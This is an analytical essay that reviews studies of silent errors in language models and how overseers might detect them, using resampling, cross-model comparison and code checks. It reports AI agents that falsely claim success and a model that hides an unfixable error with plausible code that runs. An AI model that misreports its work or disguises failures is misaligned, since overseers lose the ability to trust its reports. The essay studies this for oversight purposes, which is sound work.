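The totals in Potts and Sudhof's paper suggest that most invisible failures came from single-message conversations, although the two researchers argue otherwise. If half of the failures in longer conversations were invisible, at least 70% of all invisible failures must have come from single-message ones. Using the paper's 41.7% failure rate for a sample of single-message conversations instead puts that share at just over half. The 79% figure therefore reflects how people use chatbots as much as how well errors are hidden.

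To see whether newer models differ, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message prompts from the log and collected new replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Failures fell from 41.7% of the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. Potts and Sudhof report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user read or answered the new replies, so there were no reactions to record, and almost all the failures would have counted as invisible however obvious they were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that failures became rarer, but it provides no evidence about whether users would notice those that remain.

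The annotators also tagged specific problems in each reply, and these tags are more informative about the mix. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two annotators agreed on the original conversations. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Problem | Original replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting off topic | 74 | 0 | 0.42 |
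| Repetition | 7 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Stalled conversation | 167 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Answering without asking for clarification | 790 | 434 | 0.21 |
| Silent assumption | 316 | 199 | 0.20 |
| Doing more than the user asked | 344 | 558 | 0.10 |
| Malfunction | 30 | 69 | 0.78 |

Off-topic replies and repetition vanished, while silent assumptions fell by only 37%. This suggests, though only tentatively, that hidden failures are more persistent than visible ones. The annotators agreed only weakly about silent assumptions, and an assumption is an error only if it turns out to be wrong. For example, someone who asks for a recipe without saying how many people are coming may be happy with one for four.

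Two of the problems, doing more than the user asked and malfunctioning, became more common. The first is easy to see when it makes a reply too long, although the annotators barely agreed on it. Malfunctions more than doubled and had the highest annotator agreement in the table. Potts and Sudhof suggest that users may now expect more of AI, but that can't explain the increases, because the prompts were the same in both columns. The increases are another exception to the idea that progress removes visible failures first.

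The annotators may also have missed more silent errors in the new replies than in the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tagged the replies and also wrote most of the new ones. Potts and Sudhof point out that these annotators could judge the old replies reliably because they were much more capable than the models that wrote them. They had no such advantage when judging their own replies. A model that treats a false claim as true when writing a reply will probably do the same when marking it. The newer models may therefore fail more often than the study reports, with silent errors making up much of the difference.

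The mix of users can also change the share of errors that are visible. In the original log, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. If better models lead people to ask about subjects they know less well, users will complain about fewer errors even if the errors are no subtler.

### Measuring the correlation across models

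None of these studies calculates a correlation between visible failures and silent errors for models of different capability. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* comes closest, in the second half of its experiment. After asking the models directly, the researchers added a step that prompted each model to question itself about its knowledge before answering. If a question failed this step, the software recorded "I don't know" instead of an answer.

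Comparing the two runs shows roughly how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. GPT-5.5 declined 15% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 41.0% to 29.7% of the total. So about 11 of every 15 questions it declined, or 75%, were ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Among the questions it still answered, 35% of the answers were wrong, which gives a lift of 2.2. The same calculation for all five models gives:

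| Model | Questions declined | Would have been wrong, of those declined | Wrong, of those answered | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 62% | 34% | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 17% | 90% | 31% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16% | 74% | 33% | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 78% | 33% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 75% | 35% | 2.2 |

The lift shows no trend from the weakest model to the strongest, so this result doesn't support the idea that a visible sign of trouble must become less informative as models improve. The test is rough, though. A model may change an answer after questioning itself, and the five models did about equally well on these questions, so the test may not capture the differences in their capability. An "I don't know" produced by a special procedure may also behave differently from a clumsy sentence or a rambling paragraph.

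A model's stated confidence is another visible sign. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to match anonymous writing samples to their writers' ages. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time and reported an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol, released by the same company about two years later, was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%. It also refused to guess in 15 sessions, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, another recent model, never refused. DeepSeek V4 was among the most confident models in every condition and the least accurate in one, so the improvement depends on the developer.

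A model's average confidence can match its average accuracy even if its confidence doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A model that reported 64% confidence in every answer would match just as well, but its confidence would have no correlation with its errors. To measure the correlation, a researcher would need to compare the error rates of more and less confident answers, separately for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o.

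Across whole models, visible failures can lose their predictive value because there are few silent errors to predict. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several failed outright on at least one run but were almost perfectly accurate whenever they finished.

A direct test would put the same questions to several generations of models, with separate, blind labels for visible failures and silent errors. The main obstacle is that recent models rarely fail visibly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no off-topic replies in 2,000, so nobody can calculate how often its off-topic replies are wrong. If 36% of visibly faulty answers contain a silent error, as in the invented model described earlier, a researcher needs about 350 visibly faulty answers to estimate that figure to within five percentage points. Collecting that many takes about 5,200 answers in total if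 6.8% have a visible failure, and about 52,000 if 0.68% do. An expert must still check each visibly faulty answer.

The choice of questions can also create a false trend. Questions that range from easy to hard for a weak model may all be easy for a strong one, and the lift will then fall because difficulty no longer varies enough to produce an association. Researchers could avoid this by choosing questions for each model so that its error rates cover a similar range, or by reporting results separately at each level of difficulty, as Zhou and colleagues did for avoidance.

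Part of the work could start now, because Potts and Sudhof have released their data and code. The data include tags for factual errors, repetition, off-topic replies and self-contradiction, so anyone could count how often these tags occur together in the original replies. Someone would first need to check the automatic tags by hand, because the halo effect may have influenced them.

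## Does asking the same question again expose silent errors?

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a silent error without outside knowledge, because conflicting answers can't all be right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Each answer was fluent and specific on its own.

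### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* measures how much the replies differ in meaning. Comparing them word for word would produce many false alarms, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further.

The first step is to sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues took ten at a temperature of 1, plus one at a temperature of 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer and marked right or wrong. The second step is to group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question asks for the capital of France. Another language model makes this judgement. The third step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

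entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose six of ten replies about paracetamol give the limit as eight tablets, in wordings such as "no more than eight" and "4 grams, or eight tablets". Three give twelve and one gives six. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "eight" would also score 2.30.

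This simple version of the method needs only the text of the replies. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them, but the two performed about equally well.

Grouping can go wrong, as when the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date and so reported uncertainty where there was none. Long replies need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different events. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

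The *AUROC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") measures how well such scores separate wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer has higher entropy than every right one, while 0.5 is the value expected if entropy were unrelated to correctness. Unlike lift and phi, the AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between high and low entropy.

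Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Three alternatives scored about 0.69 to 0.70: entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, asking the model whether its answer was true, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state. Repeated sampling therefore exposes many errors that can't be seen in a single answer.

### Errors that never change

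If a model gives the same answer all ten times, the entropy is 0 whether that answer is "twelve" or "eight". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training text contained a common misconception.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They first recorded each model's answer to a question at a temperature of zero. If it was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 matched the first answer in meaning, and *inconsistent* if any differed. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion, on science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

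Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The paper gives these counts only in charts.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods could tell each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
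|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The AUROC of 0.46 follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has already been sampled 16 times with matching answers, so its entropy will nearly always be zero when it is sampled again. A right answer can't have a lower entropy than that. If all the errors and 92% of the right answers had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.46.

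The other rows are more informative, because those methods don't depend on repeated answers. They all did worse on self-consistent errors too, so these errors also resemble right answers in ways other than being repeated. The classifier still did much better than chance, but it needs access to the model's internal state and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

These results imply that repeated sampling should become less useful as self-consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors. If a quarter of errors were self-consistent, the scores above would combine to an AUROC of about 0.78. If half were, it would be 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81 for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But they used older models and a higher temperature, either of which could explain the difference.

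Whether asking again exposes an error depends a lot on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer is 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and the chance of 15 repeats rises to 83%. The same error would usually count as inconsistent at a temperature of 1 and self-consistent at 0.5.

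The number of self-consistent errors can also stay steady even if many of the questions that produce them change. A larger model may get some of these questions right but consistently give the same wrong answer to others on which a smaller model's answers varied. Tan and colleagues report totals and don't track individual questions from one model to the next.

### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* seems to point the other way. In that paper, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error on each question into two parts:

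error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. One version of the calculation represents each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Bias² is then the squared distance between the average list and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between each list and the average list.

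For the ten paracetamol replies, the average list is 0.6 for eight tablets, 0.3 for twelve and 0.1 for six. Bias² is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26 and variance is 0.54, so variance makes up 68% of the error. If all ten replies gave twelve tablets, bias² would be 2 and variance 0. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". The term refers to inconsistency between replies, each of which may be clearly written.

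They measured this share in Qwen3 reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each model answered every question 30 times at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, since longer reasoning went with lower accuracy.

On easy questions, the variance share fell as models grew. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Larger models had both lower bias and lower variance, but on hard questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias. The pattern was similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in another model family, Gemma 3. Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

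### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies agree on easy questions. If inconsistent errors fall while self-consistent errors hold steady, the variance share should fall, as it did for Qwen3. Tan and colleagues did not separate their questions by difficulty, so we can't tell from their totals what happened on the hardest ones.

The studies also measure different things. Tan and colleagues count whole errors, and Hägele and colleagues divide up the total amount of error. An invented example with 100 questions shows that both sets of findings can be true of the same answers. Each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one:

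| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Questions answered wrong 70% of the time | 40 | 0 |
| Questions answered wrong 30% of the time | 0 | 40 |
| Questions always answered right | 50 | 50 |
| Self-consistent errors | 10 | 10 |
| Inconsistent errors | 40 | 0 |
| Total bias² | 59.2 | 27.2 |
| Total variance | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Variance share | 22% | 38% |

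Inconsistent errors disappear because Tan's method starts from the most likely answer, and the larger model's most likely answer to those 40 questions is now right. Self-consistent errors don't change. Yet the variance share rises, because the 40 questions have much less bias and just as much variance as before. For an overseer who takes the most likely answer, resampling would become useless for spotting errors, even though variance makes up a larger share of the total error.

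The studies also sampled answers differently. Hägele and colleagues gave the model ten different sets of worked examples for each question, with three answers to each set, and changing the examples probably added some variance. Long reasoning also gives repeated answers more chances to diverge, and Tan's models were not reasoning models. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question by length, the longer ones had a clearly higher variance share, with similar accuracy.

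The choice of models may also matter. Llama 3 is the only model generation in both studies, and it was the exception to Hägele's trend on hard MMLU questions.

Researchers could settle the question with one experiment. They would give the same questions, from easy to very hard, to every size of several model families, with and without reasoning. They would sample each question at least 30 times at two temperatures, keeping the prompt fixed in one run and varying it in another. They would report self-consistent errors and the variance share at each level of difficulty, and track each question across model sizes. If self-consistent errors on the hardest questions held steady while the variance share rose, both studies would be right. If self-consistent errors fell there, Tan's finding would apply mainly to easier questions. For an overseer, the number of self-consistent errors per hundred answers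 matters most, because resampling can't catch them.

### Agreement on hard questions

A larger set of samples suggests that self-consistent errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Fifty-three members of a graduate course had collected the answers, sampling each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. Agreement among the 50 answers correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59).

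On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The last two columns below are calculated from Ding's figures. Each pair of rows compares two models on the same questions.

| Model | Majority answer wrong | At least 80% agreement | Wrong, with such agreement | Wrong, without it | Errors that have such agreement |
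|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% | 67% | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

An overseer who trusted any answer with 80% agreement would miss 71% of the full model's errors, compared with 46% of the mini model's. Low agreement was also a weaker warning of error for the full model, with a lift of 1.4 against 1.9. In both pairs, a greater share of the larger model's errors had high agreement. But the full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the mini model on these questions, so the second pair doesn't show what happens when a model becomes more capable.

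Step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect. When the students told GPT-4.1 mini to reason before answering, the share of errors with high agreement fell from 48% to 39%, and accuracy rose. This fits the idea that wrong answers vary more when a model reasons first, which may partly explain why Hägele's reasoning models were less consistent on hard questions.

Taking more samples from the same model won't help much with these errors. If a model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, a thousand samples will give a more precise estimate of that rate without showing that the answer is wrong. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stable preference for one wrong answer to each question could explain why samples agree on wrong answers. They estimated how often a model chose each answer, then simulated runs by drawing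 each answer independently from those frequencies. For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on competition maths. For five open models, they reproduced nearly all of it.

### Changing the prompt

A model that gives the same wrong answer to fifteen identical requests may still answer differently when the wording or layout of the request changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this *prompt multiplicity*, where prompts that give a model similar overall accuracy can produce different answers to individual questions. They measure it as the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers.

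One test on Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, changed only the order of the options. Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time whatever the order, but it changed its answer to 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was equally accurate but changed its answer to only 31%. When asked how to treat a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, in every order. Shuffling the options would have exposed an error only in the version without instruction training, which kept changing its choice.

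On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, most errors persisted across prompts. The larger models in the study changed their answers to only 17% to 23% of the questions. For this test, the researchers shuffled the worked examples in the prompt instead of the answer options. That may affect a model's answers less, so the method may explain some of the difference between the two tests.

The same study suggests that many error detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. The researchers applied four common detectors to three sets of questions and compared average scores across 16 models. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. Because these tests compared averages, the detectors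 may do better on individual answers than the results imply.

Letting a model retrieve documents can make some of its persistent errors inconsistent. When Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search, overall errors fell, but some questions the model had always got wrong now received varying answers, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. This inconsistency is a nuisance for users, but it means rewording a question could expose the error.

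### Why a second model helps

A self-consistent error often reflects something particular to one model, such as a gap in its training data. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the two models' answers to the other questions would reveal the problem if Llama answered correctly or gave a different wrong answer.

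Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, though, and a weak second model will disagree with many right answers. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen2.5 14B and probably answers more questions correctly. The overlap might be higher between two equally capable models.

Tan and colleagues used this finding to build a *cross-model probe*, which doesn't require the second model to answer the question at all. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier examines its internal state for signs of an error. Another classifier does the same with the first model's internal state. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

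score = (1 − λ) × (first model's score) + λ × (second model's score)

The researchers chose the weight λ that worked best on a separate set of answers. Adding the second model raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the classifiers on TriviaQA and tested them on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

Even a small second model helped a little. For Qwen2.5 7B, the first model's internal state alone gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845, and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's state added nothing useful.

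### Do stronger models share more errors?

A second model helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

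These figures don't contradict Tan's 9.6%. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan's figure also includes questions that the second model got right. For example, if Llama had been wrong on 16% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors, and had given the same wrong answer as Qwen in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Errors in the answer key might explain part of it, because when the key is wrong, strong models that agree on the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake.

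Research from 2026 mostly supports the trend, though in narrower settings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two replies was better. Errors by leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as between Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and an open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but describes that check as exploratory.

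*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasts probably exaggerate how much models share errors, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors make voting less useful, but comparing models can still expose mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model had given the right answer about 90% of the time. An overseer who checked every disagreement would have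 had a chance to catch those errors, but would also have had to check many right answers.

Even this comparison misses some errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on a wrong answer to 2% to 3% of 198 science problems. In one problem, all four gave the energy per mole, but the answer key had the energy per gram. The models had made the same assumption about which quantity to give, so neither resampling nor comparing their answers could reveal the mismatch.

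Choosing a second model from another company doesn't guarantee different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. An overseer can measure the overlap by giving both models a few hundred questions with known answers. The second model also has to be reasonably accurate, because one that guessed at random would share few of the first model's errors but would also disagree with most of the first model's right answers.

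## Do code that runs and agents that report success hide their errors?

Comparing answers can show that they differ, but not which one is right. Running a program is a more direct check because it shows what the program does. Programs also fail at distinct stages, which makes code a good test case for the difference between visible failures and silent errors.

A program can fail at four stages. It may not parse, which means the computer can't read it as valid code. It may parse but crash when it runs. It may run but fail its tests, which compare its output with the right answer for a few chosen inputs. It may also pass its tests and then fail in use, on an input nobody tested. Anyone can see a parsing error or a crash, but only someone with the right test can see that the output is wrong. A fault that appears only in use stays silent until somebody notices the damage.

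### One faulty program

Suppose a hospital asks a model for a short program that decides whether a patient may take more paracetamol. The limit is eight tablets in any 24 hours. After three repairs, the model produces this version in the language Python:

```
def may_take(doses, now, tablets):
    today = [d for d in doses if d.time.date() == now.date()]
    return sum(d.tablets for d in today) + tablets <= 8
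```

Each version had a fault that showed at a later stage than the one before:

| Version | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | A closing bracket is missing | Python cannot parse the program |
| Second | It says `d.tablet` instead of `d.tablets` | The program crashes at the first recorded dose |
| Third | The last line leaves out `+ tablets` | A test fails: a patient who has had eight tablets may take two more |
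| Fourth | It counts tablets since midnight, not over 24 hours | Every test passes, because each one uses times from a single day |

A patient takes two tablets at 10 a.m., 2 p.m., 6 p.m. and 10 p.m., then asks for two more at 2 a.m. The program finds no doses on the new date and allows the dose, for a total of ten tablets in 16 hours. This midnight fault was in the program from the first version. It was the most dangerous fault, and each repair removed a warning sign without fixing it. Someone who saw only the fourth version would therefore have less reason to suspect it than someone who had watched the first three fail.

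When a fault shows also depends on the programming language. For *Unreliable in Practice*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected faulty programs that seven models wrote in four languages for 1,651 programming-contest problems. One common fault is overflow, where a result is too large for the space set aside for it. Rust's built-in checks stop the program when this happens. The researchers counted 2,508 such crashes in Rust, but only 62 in C++, 145 in C and 220 in Java. The models attempted the same problems equally often in each language, so many overflows in the other three probably went unnoticed, because programs in those languages carry on with a wrong number.

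### Do failures move to later stages in stronger models?

Stronger models make far fewer early mistakes, such as syntax errors. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, asked models to annotate 110 programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program does what its specification says. Syntax errors spoiled 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Later failures also became rarer. With up to ten attempts and the verifier's error messages, GPT-4 succeeded on 35% of the programs and Opus on 96%.

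Most of the remaining failures were still visible, because the verifier rejected the annotations. The bigger danger is a specification that is easy to satisfy but wrong. In one attempt, Opus wrote a specification for a search program that should return an item's position, or −1 if the item is missing. The specification also allowed −2, −3 and so on. The verifier accepted the code, and only the tests exposed the mistake. This happened in 7 of the 165 failed attempts that Faria and colleagues examined. In the final versions, 4 of the 110 specifications still differed from the researchers' own in unusual cases.

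*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 224 tasks on the server side of web applications. The agent edits the code, and in 92 of the tasks it must also set up the software that the service needs in order to start. The benchmark then launches the service and sends it requests. Missing files or folders caused 76 failures for the small model Qwen3-8B and 19 for GPT-5. Logic errors were prominent among the larger models' failures, with 30 for GPT-5 and 49 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

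These counts don't show that larger models make more logic errors, because a program that can't find its files stops before a logic error can appear. Even GPT-5 often failed early. On the 92 set-up tasks, fewer than half of its services started, but more than 80% of those that started passed the tests, so at least five-sixths of its failures came before any test could run. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were more evenly split, with about 22% of its services failing to start and another 16% starting but failing the tests.

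Nogueira and colleagues argue that basic mistakes are still common. All seven of their models left out imports (the lines that load standard tools), used variables they had not defined or mixed up types of data. But none of the seven was a leading model in 2026. Four were small open models from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder families, and the others were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The differences between them were also large:

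| Model | Compile errors in C++ | Missing imports among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 1,331 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 532 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 198 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 102 | 1 |

The researchers added gpt-oss-120b to give a more up-to-date picture, and at most about 1% of its C++ programs failed to compile. The study shows that trivial errors persist in small and older models, but its figures for gpt-oss-120b suggest that they can become rare.

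The study covers only programs that failed to compile or crashed, so it can't show how often the models' code ran but gave wrong results. Most of the models then saw their error messages and tried again, which often replaced a visible failure with one that only a test could reveal. Among programs whose compile error disappeared, 80% to 93% still failed their tests, depending on the type of error, and the rate was highest for undefined variables.

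In these models, a compile error was a strong sign that something else was wrong with the program. Calculating the lift would also require the failure rate of programs that compiled the first time, which could be high too. Hard problems probably caused many of both the compile errors and the deeper ones.

### An impossible fix

A model can also hide a failure by making an error message go away without solving the problem. Jamie Twiss, who runs the credit-risk company Carrington Labs, tested this for *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a January 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*. He used a short Python program that was meant to add 1 to a column called "index_value" in a data table that had no such column. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. The fault was in the data, so no change to the code could solve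 the problem.

In nine of ten trials, GPT-4 wrote either an explanation that the column was probably missing or code that would report the problem. In the other trial, it repeated the original program. GPT-4.1 listed the table's columns for the user to check in nine trials. In all ten of its trials, GPT-5 used each row's position in the table instead of the missing column. Its code runs and fills the new column with numbers unrelated to the data the user wanted. Twiss reports a similar trend in Claude models.

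Ten out of ten is good evidence of how often GPT-5 responds this way to this prompt (the 95% confidence interval is 69% to 100%). But it is only one prompt, and an unusual one. The name "index_value" makes the row's position a plausible guess, and the ban on commentary discouraged the model from explaining that it was guessing. A coding agent with access to the table could have checked the columns first. Across the many requests in *Refusing the Impossible*, larger models made things up less often when a task was theoretically impossible.

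Twiss also argues that coding assistants have been getting worse in general. *November Inflection* (2026) describes the opposite experience, that new models released in late 2025, especially Opus 4.5, could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. Both accounts are programmers' impressions, and they are partly compatible, because a model can solve more problems than its predecessor and still be more likely to disguise its failures on the ones it can't solve.

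### Patches that pass their tests

Ordinary tests often miss security faults because they use inputs a normal user would type, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results. They first checked whether the code parsed and whether it passed the available tests. They then ran a scanner for insecure code and applied a formula that estimates how easily an attacker could exploit it. The scanner or the formula flagged 252 results that had passed the first two checks, and the researchers read these and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

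In one task, the program built an operating system command from a user's text. An attacker could add a second command to that text, and the computer would run both. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but it kept the line that ran the command. The tests used only harmless text, so the patch passed.

Of the 170 failures, 82 lacked a necessary protection and 36 had an incomplete one that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, the agent introduced a new weakness. Incomplete protections had the highest average risk score, and they may be the hardest to notice because a reader who sees a safeguard in the code may assume it works.

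The 170 failures make up 17% of the results, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often agents write insecure code. The researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular patterns, and newer models may do better. They also read only the results that the scanner or the formula flagged, so they may have missed other failures.

Several of the systems had a reviewer, the same model instructed to check the work, but it rarely caught the weakness. In one run, the planning agent didn't specify that users should have access to files in only one folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result because the program had all the requested functions. Using a different agent system often wouldn't have helped either. On 26 tasks, at least three systems left the same type of weakness, accounting for 107 of the 170 failures. All seven systems ran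 the same model, so agreement between them was poor evidence that a patch was safe.

### Agents that report success

An agent often ends a task by telling the user that the task is done. This report is a *false success* if the system's state shows that the task is not done. For example, an airline's agent may say it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success on two benchmarks that check the final state of a database. In AppWorld, agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as making a payment or sorting a music library, and can then record either "success" or "fail". Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record.

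That percentage is higher than the hidden share for these agents because Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything, which is a visible failure. If all of those runs came from the same two agent designs, the hidden share would be 29%, so the true figure lies between 29% and 76%. Two other designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, so their reports gave no information about whether they had succeeded. The models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, are all now old.

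In the other benchmark, tau2-bench, newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, act as customer-service agents for a simulated customer. Advani sorted their failed runs by the wording of the last message, and a manual check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

| Type of service | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
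| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Altogether, 616 of the 9,876 runs (6%) ended in false success. Most runs succeeded, so a report of success was usually true. If agents reported success in every successful run, about 7% of all reports of success were false.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30% to 35%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it acts, but it tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. These results suggest that false success depends heavily on the developer, and that reasoning alone doesn't prevent it.

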